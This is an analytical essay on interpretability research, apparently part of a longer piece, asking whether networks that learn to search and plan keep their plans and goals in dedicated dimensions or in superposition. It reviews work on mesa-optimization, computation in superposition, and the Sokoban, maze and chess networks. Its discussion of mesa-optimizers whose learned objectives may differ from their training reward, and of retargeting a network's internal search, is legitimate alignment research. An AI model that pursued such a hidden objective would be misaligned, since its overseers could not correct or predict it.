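Written reasoning gives a rough idea of how density and importance can differ. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. It classified 15.5% of the sentences as stating or choosing a plan, 14.0% as expressing doubt or going back on an earlier step, and 32.7% as carrying out calculations.

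To measure how much a sentence affected the final answer, the researchers had the model continue from that point 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it, then compared the answers. Of the continuations without it, they counted only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. Planning and doubting sentences changed the answers more than calculations or recalled facts did. The calculations were necessary, but the model would usually have done them anyway once it had its plan.

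Planning in these solutions was therefore important but not dense. If a model without a bias has one dimension for two features, a feature active on 15.5% of inputs must be about 12 times as important as the other to get the dimension. Planning's effect on the final answer is not the same as its effect on the training loss, so it is unclear whether planning is that important. Bogdan and colleagues also studied sentences that the model wrote, and the features behind those sentences may be active at other times too.

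A signal that a search is under way would be an on-or-off feature. The loss from dropping it is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the share of inputs on which the search runs. The signal is most worth representing if the search runs about half the time, and a network that always searches doesn't need it. A linear classifier trained on the last layer of the reasoning model could tell the types of sentence apart fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.71 out of 1, so the model's activations do contain information of this kind. This doesn't show whether the information has its own dimensions, since a classifier can also read features that overlap with others.

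When a model should always reason, a bias can supply the signal to do so. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train only fixed vectors added to a model's activations. For nearly all the models and datasets tested, this improved accuracy about as much as training all the weights. The researchers' working assumption is that a fixed vector can only amplify features the model already has. If so, the models already had the features they needed for this kind of reasoning, and training mostly switched them on.

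### One search or many heuristics?

All of this assumes that a network uses one search, with recognisable parts, for many problems. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post written in winter 2022, argues that this is unlikely in current architectures. It expects a "messy stack of heuristics" that borrows from different search methods. The post compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree of possible moves and relies on rules of thumb learned during years of slower analysis.

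If that is right, few search features would be dense, because each heuristic would be active only in the situations it fits. The post predicts, for example, that GPT-3 would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although the same tree search could handle both.

A feed-forward network passes information through each layer only once, so repeating a search step would require a separate copy of that step in each layer, and a network with *n* layers could take at most *n* steps. Because superposition allows a layer to do many things at once, the post argues that the network would use its space better by combining several steps or storing compressed heuristics.

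One commenter thinks these claims contradict each other. They argue that if superposition lets a layer do so much at once, the network has room to repeat a search step in every layer, especially if a general search lowers the loss on many tasks. The person who replied thought that each copy still takes up space the network could use for something else, but was very unsure about this.

The two sides seem to mean different kinds of space, since superposition makes room for features in the activations, while copies of a search step take up weights. All the copies could read from and write to the same directions in the residual stream, so a search repeated over 30 layers would need no more dimensions than a search in a single layer. Repetition would also make those directions more important, because each copy would depend on what the previous ones had written. So if the commenter is right, the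 case for dedicated search dimensions is stronger than it would be for a single-layer search.

Neither side had much direct evidence. The post mentions that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was rated above the best human players even without its tree search. But the post acknowledges that the network could have achieved this either by simulating moves internally or by using very good heuristics.

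The commenter points to 12-layer transformers that learned from examples in their prompt about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues suggest in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* that the transformer architecture favours optimization within a single forward pass. This is evidence that feed-forward networks can learn iterative procedures, but it doesn't show that they learn to search for plans, because fitting a model to examples is different from comparing plans.

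A more practical test in the same thread uses the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The post predicts that a network trained on small versions of the problem would not learn the standard step-by-step algorithm. The commenter expects the network to learn the algorithm if it has more layers than the maximum weight. According to the reply, finding the algorithm in a trained network would change the view behind the post "quite a bit".

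*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the work that introduced the term, gives an economic argument for heuristics. Developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it once, so it usually makes sense to do the optimizing during training and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics. The paper also notes that this approach was already causing problems in games such as Go and chess, which have too many positions to prepare for in advance, so searching during play is more useful.

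NicholasKees and janus suggest that training may favour modules that interact through only a few variables, because if many parts of a network depend on each other, most changes to one part will break something else. But they also note that a transformer would have to learn a subroutine again for every layer that uses it.

A module in this sense doesn't need its own dimensions. It could receive its few inputs along directions that overlap with those of other features, if the interference was small enough. But hundreds of separate heuristics could read the same goal from one dedicated dimension. So if a search were shown to be diffuse, dedicated dimensions would be less likely for its plans but still possible for its goal.

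### A separate slot for the goal

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding a network's internal search process and the network's own concept of what its developers want, such as following the user's intentions. The developers would then set that concept as the search's target. This would only work if the search took its goal as a separate input that someone could change.

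In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that training should favour such a search. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A search that accepts any start and destination can solve these by calling itself, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate procedure for each one. Useful heuristics also often don't depend on the goal. In a maze, heading straight towards the destination is a reasonable first guess wherever the destination is.

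Commenters on the original proposal doubted that a network would stay this general. If it has only one goal, training could fill it with heuristics that work only for that goal. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with evaluation rules specialised for winning. Making it keep as many pawns as possible instead would require replacing those rules and recomputing its tables of endgame positions. The constant-goal argument supports this objection, since training can build a fixed goal into every weight that evaluates a plan.

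The answer in the thread is that the goals of the smaller problems change even if the overall goal doesn't. A search that calls itself needs somewhere to store its current subgoal. This slot would be active throughout the search and vary a great deal, so it is probably the best candidate for a goal with its own dimensions. But the proposal requires changing the goal of the "outermost call", the thread's term for the search that starts all the others, and that goal may be constant. The network could use a bias to write it into the slot at the beginning and then overwrite it with subgoals. Someone reading the slot at a random moment would then probably find a subgoal such as "get to Sacramento" instead of the final destination.

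### What depends on the architecture

The recursion argument requires a network that can reuse its weights. In a comment on the follow-up, Ivan Vendrov accepts that recursion favours a general search, but only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into the same layers. Transformers don't do this within a single pass. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says that its arguments would all need rethinking for architectures with more recurrence. The Sokoban network is recurrent and runs its three layers three times before each move, so a general search in it would not contradict the post's expectations for transformers.

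The other arguments depend less on architecture. Any network can benefit from compressing its search space or keeping its parts modular. A network with or without recurrence can also store a constant goal in its weights, as long as it has biases or something equivalent.

Language models that write out their reasoning fall somewhere in between. Each pass is still feed-forward, but the model applies the same weights to every new token and can attend to its earlier output. It can therefore repeat a search step across tokens as many times as needed, even if it can't within one pass. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged about 4,200 tokens. A plan stated near the start of such a solution could guide the rest without any plan feature staying active throughout, because the model can attend to the text of the plan when generating later tokens.

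## Can a search be computed in superposition?

A language model can reread a plan it has written down, but a search within a single pass can use only the activations. The toy networks behind the argument for dedicated dimensions store feature values and return them unchanged. A search also has to calculate with its features to extend plans, check whether each step is possible and compare scores. If networks could not calculate reliably with overlapping features, a search would need its own dimensions no matter how sparse its plans were.

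### Logic on shared neurons

Many search steps depend on a logical AND. In Sokoban, the player can push a box right if the square to its right is free and the player can reach the square to its left. If each input is 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both are 1. But computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

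*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how to compute the ANDs of pairs of inputs with far fewer neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random set of inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs make some of these neurons fire too, but if few inputs are active at once, the average stays close to the right answer. The method works even when the inputs are in superposition, and the number of neurons then grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs.

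That growth rate leaves out some large factors. Shi and colleagues point out that even the easier version, in which every input has its own neuron, contains the eighth power of a logarithm. For a million inputs, that factor is about 25 billion, so we can't tell from the proof whether a layer of realistic size could do the same.

Computing with features also requires more accuracy than detecting them. Hänni and colleagues proved that a further layer may be unable to make the AND of two features readable if the readings for "present" and "absent" are barely separated. An observer might therefore detect two parts of a plan that the network can't combine because its activations are too noisy. Finding a readable AND also doesn't show that the network uses it, since a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable.

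*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on how much a network can compute in superposition. The number of features a layer can compute grows at most in proportion to n²/log n, where n is its number of neurons, even though the number it can represent may grow exponentially with n. For 1,000 neurons, n²/log n is about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The limit exists because the weights have to specify which functions to compute. Specifying M functions takes about M log M bits, and a layer has only about n² weights, each with a fixed number of bits.

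This limit applies to networks that can be set up to compute any list of functions from a large family. A search may need much less, because it applies the same few rules over and over. For example, the Sokoban network uses the same weights to extend a route on every square.

The number of features active at once may be a more serious problem for a search. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that comes close to their limit when at most two inputs are active. For v active inputs, the network it needs grows by a factor of about v·2ᵛ, ignoring a logarithmic factor. That is 8 for two inputs and about 10,000 for ten. For the twenty active route pieces in the earlier Sokoban example, it is about 21 million. A better construction may exist, but a search that compares many plans at once is much harder to fit into this one than a search that considers them one at a time.

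### What an always-active search costs the other features

We can estimate how much a search would disturb the features it shares dimensions with. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and every feature has a random direction of length 1. The overlap between two directions is as likely to be positive as negative, and its average square is 1/1000. If a later layer reads a feature by measuring along its direction, every other active feature of strength 1 adds its overlap with that direction to the reading. With 100 other ordinary features active, the interference has a typical size of √(100/1000), or 0.32, compared with a true value of 1.

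A search might add 50 features that are always active, each with the value +1 or −1, for example to distinguish left from right. If they share the space with the ordinary features, the interference rises to √(150/1000), or 0.39. If the network reserves 50 dimensions for them instead, the ordinary features have only 950 dimensions left, but their interference is √(100/950), which is still 0.32. The search features' own interference falls from 0.39 to zero.

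More generally, suppose that k ordinary features are active in d dimensions, and that the search has m features, each active on a share q of inputs. The average squared interference for an ordinary feature is (k + qm)/d if the search shares the space and k/(d − m) if it has m dimensions to itself. Reserving dimensions gives the lower value when

q > k/(d − m).

The right-hand side is the number of active ordinary features per remaining dimension, which is 100/950, or about 10%, in the example. A search feature should get its own dimension if it is active more often than that. Unlike the two-feature threshold, this rule doesn't depend on importance, because the network keeps every feature either way. The rule also leaves out the benefit to the search itself, so reserving dimensions could be worthwhile at a lower density if the network needs to read the search features accurately.

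A bias can cancel a constant search feature, so only a feature's variation counts as interference. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, q(1 − q) replaces q in the rule, so reserving a dimension is worthwhile in the example only if the feature is active between about 12% and 88% of the time. A bias doesn't reduce the interference from a feature that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half.

The calculation also assumes that active features all have the same strength. A feature twice as strong would add four times as much squared interference. The random directions used in the calculation give close to the lowest possible average interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that with F features in d dimensions and a linear readout, the average squared interference between pairs can't fall below (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). For a million features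 in 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.1% below the 1/1000 used above. A trained network can still do better by separating features that are active together, as the toy networks did.

Networks can also remove small amounts of interference with a ReLU and a negative bias. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues prove in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that, for a randomly chosen set of active features, this can recover exactly which features are active with high probability if there are at most on the order of d/log n of them, where n is the total number of features. For this to work on every possible set, the limit drops to around √d. The stricter limit may be more relevant to a search, because the search's features tend to be active together, so any unlucky overlap between them would recur every time the search ran.

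Thresholding makes an always-active search look much more disruptive. Suppose the layer has a million on-or-off features and treats any reading above 0.5 as active. If the interference follows a bell curve, about 11 features can be active before the layer makes more than one false detection per input. Adding 50 always-active search features to the same space would cause about 21,000 false detections, and reserving 50 dimensions for them would reduce that to about two. The break-even density is then only 11 active features over the 950 remaining dimensions, or just over 1%. The case for giving a search its own dimensions is therefore stronger when fewer ordinary features are active at once.

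### How many circuits fit in one network

A search involves more than a set of features or single AND gates, and Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) extended the theory to whole circuits. It showed how to combine many small neural networks, each one a circuit, into one large network. Each neuron of a small network is represented by several neurons in the large one, which are shared with other circuits. Averaging over these copies recovers the original neuron's value if few of the circuits that share them are active. The number of circuits that fit depends on the large network's number of weights, not only its number of neurons.

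Their error calculations turned out to be wrong for networks with several layers. A corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, estimates that the largest number of circuits is about

T = D²/(z²c²),

where D is the number of neurons in each layer of the large network, c is the number in each layer of a circuit, and z is the number of circuits active at once. The estimate leaves out constants and logarithms.

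A network with 10,000 neurons per layer can fit 1,000 circuits that are each ten neurons wide if every circuit has its own neurons. Sharing neurons raises this to a million if one circuit is active at a time and to 10,000 if ten are active, but it no longer helps once about 32 are active.

Few circuits can be active at once because each one disturbs the others. An active circuit's signal leaks into inactive circuits that share its neurons, and in the next layer the weights of those circuits carry the leaked signal back into the active ones. This error depends on the total number of circuits, because inactive circuits still have weights. A ReLU can block small errors by keeping unused neurons at zero, but it can't do this on neurons that an active circuit is using, because a neuron that passes the signal also passes the noise.

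An always-active search would keep those neurons open on every input. Suppose two ordinary circuits are usually active and the search is equivalent to two more. Sharing neurons with the search then cuts the number of circuits the formula allows from 250,000 to 62,500, while giving the search 20 neurons of its own cuts it only to about 249,000. In this model, reserving neurons for an always-active search is better whenever the active circuits together need fewer neurons than the layer has, which the construction already assumes. A search that runs on only a few inputs interferes only on those inputs, so there is less reason to give it its own neurons.

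The formula describes very wide networks, and a smaller one tested in *Rotations in Superposition* held far fewer circuits than the formula allows. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and hand-written weights for 557 circuits, each four neurons wide. The formula would allow 62,500 circuits if only one were active, but 557 was already close to the most the researchers could fit before errors overwhelmed the computation. If the circuits had not shared neurons, 250 would have fit.

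### Errors over repeated steps

The rotation experiment also shows that a computation in superposition can fail after a few steps. Each circuit held a point in two dimensions and rotated it by a fixed angle at every layer if a separate on-or-off signal was active. On average, the circuits did better than a trivial guess for the first three of five rotations, or the first four when only one circuit was active. The worst cases failed sooner. With two circuits active, only the first rotation worked for every circuit, and with three, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation.

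The theory predicts that errors grow slowly if the network can keep them out of unused neurons. The typical error should then rise with the square root of the number of steps from the second layer on. Without this suppression, each layer would multiply the error by √(Tc/D), where Tc/D is the number of circuit neurons per real neuron. If that ratio is 4, the error doubles at each layer. It would become 128 times larger between the second and ninth layers, compared with 2.8 times with suppression. The Sokoban network also passes through nine layers before each move.

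In the experiment, suppression broke down partway through. Once the errors were large enough, they switched on neurons that should have been inactive, and those neurons let through more errors. The researchers call this a "seizure". The on-or-off signals lasted longer than the points because each layer passed them through a step function that removed errors smaller than 0.25. A step function would also work for a plan made of on-or-off pieces. A plan's score is harder to clean up because it can take many values, so the network can't round it to 0 or 1. However, small errors in the score matter only when two plans are nearly tied.

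Recurrence could make interference between circuits worse. *Circuits in Superposition 2* changes which circuits share neurons from one layer to the next, because otherwise the same circuits keep interfering with each other and the errors become much larger. A recurrent network uses the same weights on every pass, so it can't rearrange its circuits between passes. If a search runs in a loop, the same circuits would interfere each time, and the errors could add up instead of partly cancelling out.

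Hänni and colleagues correct accumulating errors by adding a layer after every layer of logic. This lets a network imitate deep circuits on nearly all sufficiently sparse inputs, but it takes twice as many layers. If a feed-forward network can take at most one search step per layer, a search that needed this correction could take only half as many steps. Adler and Shavit's construction avoids the accumulation by recovering the exact values and encoding them again at each stage, but it becomes inefficient when many features are active. A search with its own dimensions and neurons would pick up no interference from other circuits, so it would need neither method to remove such interference, and this advantage grows with the number of steps in the search.

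### Do trained networks compute this way?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. It got a lower loss than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. But they suspected that this might not be computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than the theory suggests.

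Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. Random directions at the network's input and output mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and the network lowered its loss by learning some of this mixing. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. A network already trained with the mixing returned to the ordinary loss after further training without it.

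A later experiment produced shared computation by changing the loss. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained the same kind of network on the fourth power of its errors. With squared errors, the network still learned only half the functions. With fourth powers, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of what it would have been if it had learned only half. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output moved with them in every case they tested.

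The loss matters because it determines whether a few large errors are worse than many small ones. With squared errors, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of size ½. With fourth powers, it adds as much as 16 of them, which favors computing everything roughly. Borobia and colleagues found a similar split in 400 small networks of different widths and sparsities. But language models are trained mainly to predict tokens, with a loss that is neither of these, so the experiments don't settle which solution a model would learn for a search.

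The task matters too. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks, typically with 1,000 neurons, to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. The loss was based on squared errors, with extra weight on the rarer cases. The networks shared neurons between pairs, but each neuron was connected to every input, rather than to a small set of inputs as Hänni and colleagues had proposed. Each connection had one of two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25, apparently chosen at random.

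For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups, according to which of the two weights each input has. Adding the activity of the groups in which the inputs have the same weight, and subtracting that of the groups in which their weights differ, gives an approximate AND. Every neuron therefore contributes to every output. The networks used this dense arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own, so a search could also share neurons in a network that had room to keep it separate. When ten or more inputs were active, however, the networks tended not to use this solution, especially if they had few neurons. Some added the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

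*Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts the opposite, that each circuit uses only a small share of the neurons. The difference may come from depth. Newgas's networks compute the ANDs in a single layer from clean inputs, so there are no errors from earlier steps. In a preliminary experiment reported with *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks used few neurons per circuit only when the researchers added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from earlier layers. A search with many steps may therefore use fewer neurons than one-layer networks with clean inputs suggest, though it could still share them with other circuits.

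Language models also provide some indirect evidence. If they compute in superposition over many layers, they should suppress small errors along the directions of their features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) by disturbing models' activations along different directions. Along random directions, the effect depended only on the total size of the disturbance. Along directions likely to correspond to features, a disturbance had more effect when it was concentrated on one feature than when it was spread over several. This is what we would expect if models filter out small errors on each feature, but we can't tell from this test which computations, if any, rely on the filtering.

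Models may not need to share their neurons much. In *Rotations in Superposition*, one of the researchers describes very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, into independent parts. A layer rarely seemed to have more parts than neurons, far below the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. The researchers suspect that models reuse general circuits for many tasks that look different. If so, even a model that stores far more features than it has dimensions could have room to give a search its own neurons.

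## Where do small networks trained to plan keep their plans?

Researchers have reverse-engineered several small networks that plan. The Sokoban network has been described in the most detail, with Taufeeque and colleagues tracing much of its planning to individual weights, so it is the best network for checking whether a plan is stored in dedicated dimensions.

### Inside the Sokoban network

The network receives the board as a ten-by-ten image, with one pixel per square, and chooses one of four moves. The outer squares are always walls, which leaves an eight-by-eight area with four boxes and four targets. During training, the network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target. It made 2 billion moves on 900,000 levels.

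Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels. To update a channel's value on one square, a layer combines values from the three-by-three patch around that square. The network is convolutional because each layer uses the same weights everywhere on the board. It is also recurrent because each layer keeps its channel values from one pass to the next and from one move to the next. A plan can therefore stay in the channels while the network carries it out.

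The researchers inspected every channel and sorted the 96 into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the activation on a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Player movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave the square |
| Combined paths | 29 | Movement in two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | The player's next move |
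| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some of the movement channels are short-term and predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others are long-term and predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the push moves to a short-term channel.

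### How a route grows and wins

Planning begins when weights applied to the image activate a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets. Other weights then extend these activations into routes, one square at a time. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when something blocks it. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop routes from running past them.

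The negative values also prune bad routes. In one test level, a route growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route, through the weights that normally extend routes forwards from the boxes, until an alternative at an earlier junction became stronger. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same change prevented the pruning about 85% of the time when made in long-term channels and 49% of the time when made in short-term ones. Short-term channels also use negative values to choose between routes, which may explain the lower figure.

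The network makes that choice by having short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on each square. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, one route became slightly stronger and shut down the other within a couple of moves. The weights break such ties because they reinforce downward pushes more than pushes to the right. When the researchers removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so they can hold a plan for later without it being suppressed.

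The pattern of inhibition was in place after about 19 million of the 2 billion training moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, found that extra passes before the first move began to improve its play within the first 70 million moves of training. Rare features can take a long time to separate, but this network still had over 96% of its training left when it began to plan.

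### Do these channels hold the plan?

To test their labels, the researchers erased the memory of chosen channels before each move by setting their previous values to zero and recomputing them from the current board. This removed anything the channels held from earlier moves. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing that of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, about a quarter of the 41.3% drop from erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels. Since erasing the other channels still lowered the share, either some of the plan lies outside the path channels or the network needs to remember other things as well.

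The researchers also changed channel values in 10,000 situations to try to make the network choose a different move. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing the next-move channels in about 99%. Editing the player-movement channels worked in only 53.2%, because those channels affect the choice only when the player isn't pushing a box.

Earlier studies had read the plan with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a feature from a weighted sum of activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another network of the same design and used probes to predict whether a box would be pushed off each square and in which direction. A probe that used only a square's 32 values did almost as well as one that also used the eight squares around it. The single-square probe also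 did about equally well in all three layers. The plan for a square is therefore stored on that square, with a copy in each layer.

A probe can succeed even if the features share dimensions with others, or if the network doesn't use the direction the probe has found. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the network along the probe directions changed its move in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the player. Editing the movement channels instead changed the move more often, but this advantage is clear only for the player, because the error margins for boxes overlap.

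### Spare width

If the network stores the direction of a push in its own channel, superposition theory has two possible explanations. The feature may be active often enough and important enough to get a dedicated dimension, or the network may have enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

Density probably doesn't explain why the plan features have their own channels. By the earlier estimate, a given push direction is active on a given square only about 5% of the time, and a feature this rare would share its dimension in many of the toy networks. But the network seems to have enough channels for all its features, and toy features end up separate when there are enough dimensions, however rare they are. To predict the channels' values, the researchers used 17 features per square. Five described the board, and twelve described future box pushes, future player moves and the next move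 in each of the four directions. Splitting the box and player paths into short-term and long-term versions brings the total to 25, still fewer than the 32 channels in each layer. The network may represent features that nobody has listed, but the researchers describe the unlabelled channels as not very useful.

Convolution also provides more dimensions, because each square has its own copy of every channel. "A box will go right from here" is a different feature for each of the 64 playable squares, but these 64 features never have to share a dimension. A transformer that received the board as text would have no built-in grid, so it would have to learn how to arrange the squares' features, either across token positions or within one vector.

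The architecture also explains why the plan lines up with single channels. The network computes each channel's new value by passing numbers that belong to that channel alone through nonlinear functions and then multiplying them. This gives the layers a privileged basis. The first part of the network, which processes the image, has no nonlinearity, and the researchers couldn't interpret its individual weights. They saw a pattern only after multiplying several sets of weights together. A language model's residual stream is more like this first part, so its plans may not line up with coordinates even if they have dedicated dimensions.

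The network's redundancy also suggests that it has spare width. For example, six channels mark downward pushes of a box. Copies in several layers let a plan spread faster, since it can spread by only one square each time a layer updates, and the long-term copies keep later pushes separate from earlier ones. But a narrower network might not have room for these copies.

The solution was stable across four more networks that the researchers trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 box and player channels in each. All four had the weights that extend routes, and most had the pattern of inhibition between directions. But they were all the same width as the original. If plans have their own channels because the network has spare width, they should start to share channels in a network with far fewer of them. Such a network would test superposition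 theory better than another of the same size.

### Channels with mixed contents

Many channels represent more than one thing, even though the network has spare capacity. One is positive where a box will soon go left and negative where a box will go right, like the opposite pairs in the toy networks. Another is negative for downward pushes and positive for both upward pushes and the player's downward moves. A long-term channel for downward pushes also sometimes responds to the player's moves to the right.

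The 29 combined channels also make it harder to say what has a dedicated dimension. Suppose "box right" and "box down" each activate their own channel with strength 1 and a combined channel with strength 0.5. Their directions then overlap by 0.2, and if they overlap with nothing else, each has a capacity of 0.96. Neither strictly has a dedicated dimension, but an observer can still read each from its own channel without interference from the other.

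Nobody has measured these overlaps for the whole network. A linear combination of the 17 features predicted the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 66%, and the combined channels with 48%. The researchers treat these figures as minimums because the method misses routes that the network considered and rejected, but the labels still don't account for everything in the channels.

The network also does little except plan. The memory test compares the plan with other information about the same puzzle, such as where the targets are, so it can't show whether a network that also had to translate French and write code would keep its plans apart from everything else.

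### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim their network proves that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They point to its representation of future states, weights that encode what each push does, a process for extending routes, and activations that determine which route is chosen. They also argue that its learned values differ from its reward, because a route's strength doesn't reflect the penalty for each step.

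Their evidence is the experiment in which the network took the longer of two routes. They put two unfinished routes in the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes stopped two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route instead stopped three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on which route reached the target first and with the higher activation.

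This is good evidence about how the network chooses between routes, but weaker evidence that its objective differs from the reward. A shorter route normally finishes first, so the network's choices usually agree with the reward unless someone plants a nearly complete long route. The network also sometimes switches between boxes in a way that saves steps. The researchers can't yet explain this, so some preference for short solutions may lie outside the mechanism they found. They also suspect that the network estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels, which would make the estimate depend on the plan's length.

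The claim also depends on whether a route's strength counts as an explicitly represented objective. Even if it does, the objective is split between the object channels, the path channels and the weights, so it cannot be read from any single place.

### A goal stored eleven times

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a goal in more detail, using a 15-layer convolutional network that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

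About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 grid of values. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that track the position of the cheese. Setting just one of the 32,768 values to a high number often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network must therefore also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

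The cheese is in only one place, so "the cheese is here" is an even rarer feature of a square than a push direction in Sokoban, yet the network stores it many times over. Judging by both networks, a feature that is rare on any given square can still get plenty of space if the task depends on it and the layer is wide enough.

These channels seem to carry other information too. The researchers replaced their values with values from a different maze and checked whether this changed the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. But it also changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, which shouldn't happen if the channels held only the cheese's position. That position could still have a dedicated direction within the 11 channels.

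The top-right corner is the agent's other apparent goal. It is in the same place in every maze, so the network could store it entirely in its weights. The researchers looked for channels that follow the cheese, so their method would not have found a goal that never moves. They also did not show that the network compares routes, so this is evidence about where the network stores a goal, not about search.

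### Future moves in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, as it chose a move in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own vector of 768 numbers.

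The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each solution, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They replaced the vector of one square at a time with the vector from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, replacing the vector of the square where the player's second move would land cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares not obviously involved, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

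A probe that compared the vectors of pairs of squares identified the player's second move with up to 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. So the network stores a future move on the square where the piece will land, much as the Sokoban network stores a push on the square where it will happen.

Neither test shows how the move is stored within the 768 dimensions. Replacing a square's vector replaces everything the network represents about that square, and the probe's direction could overlap with many others. The future move is localized on the board but could still be in superposition with other facts about the same square.

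The network seems to use some of the same weights for search and for other tasks. The researchers found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking these heads from passing on information about the player's second move often made the network much less confident in the correct answer. But the researchers think the heads probably also have simpler uses, such as checking what a piece attacks now. If so, this step of the search has no dedicated weights, even if its activations have dedicated dimensions.

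Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies a lot between positions.

The network doesn't always play the move it has found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the solution but the final output was wrong, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers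 pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

Search features are less important on positions where a later layer overrides the search result, because representing that result more precisely does little to reduce the loss. An observer could also read a checkmate from the middle layers and wrongly expect the network to play it.

### Separate positions as working memory

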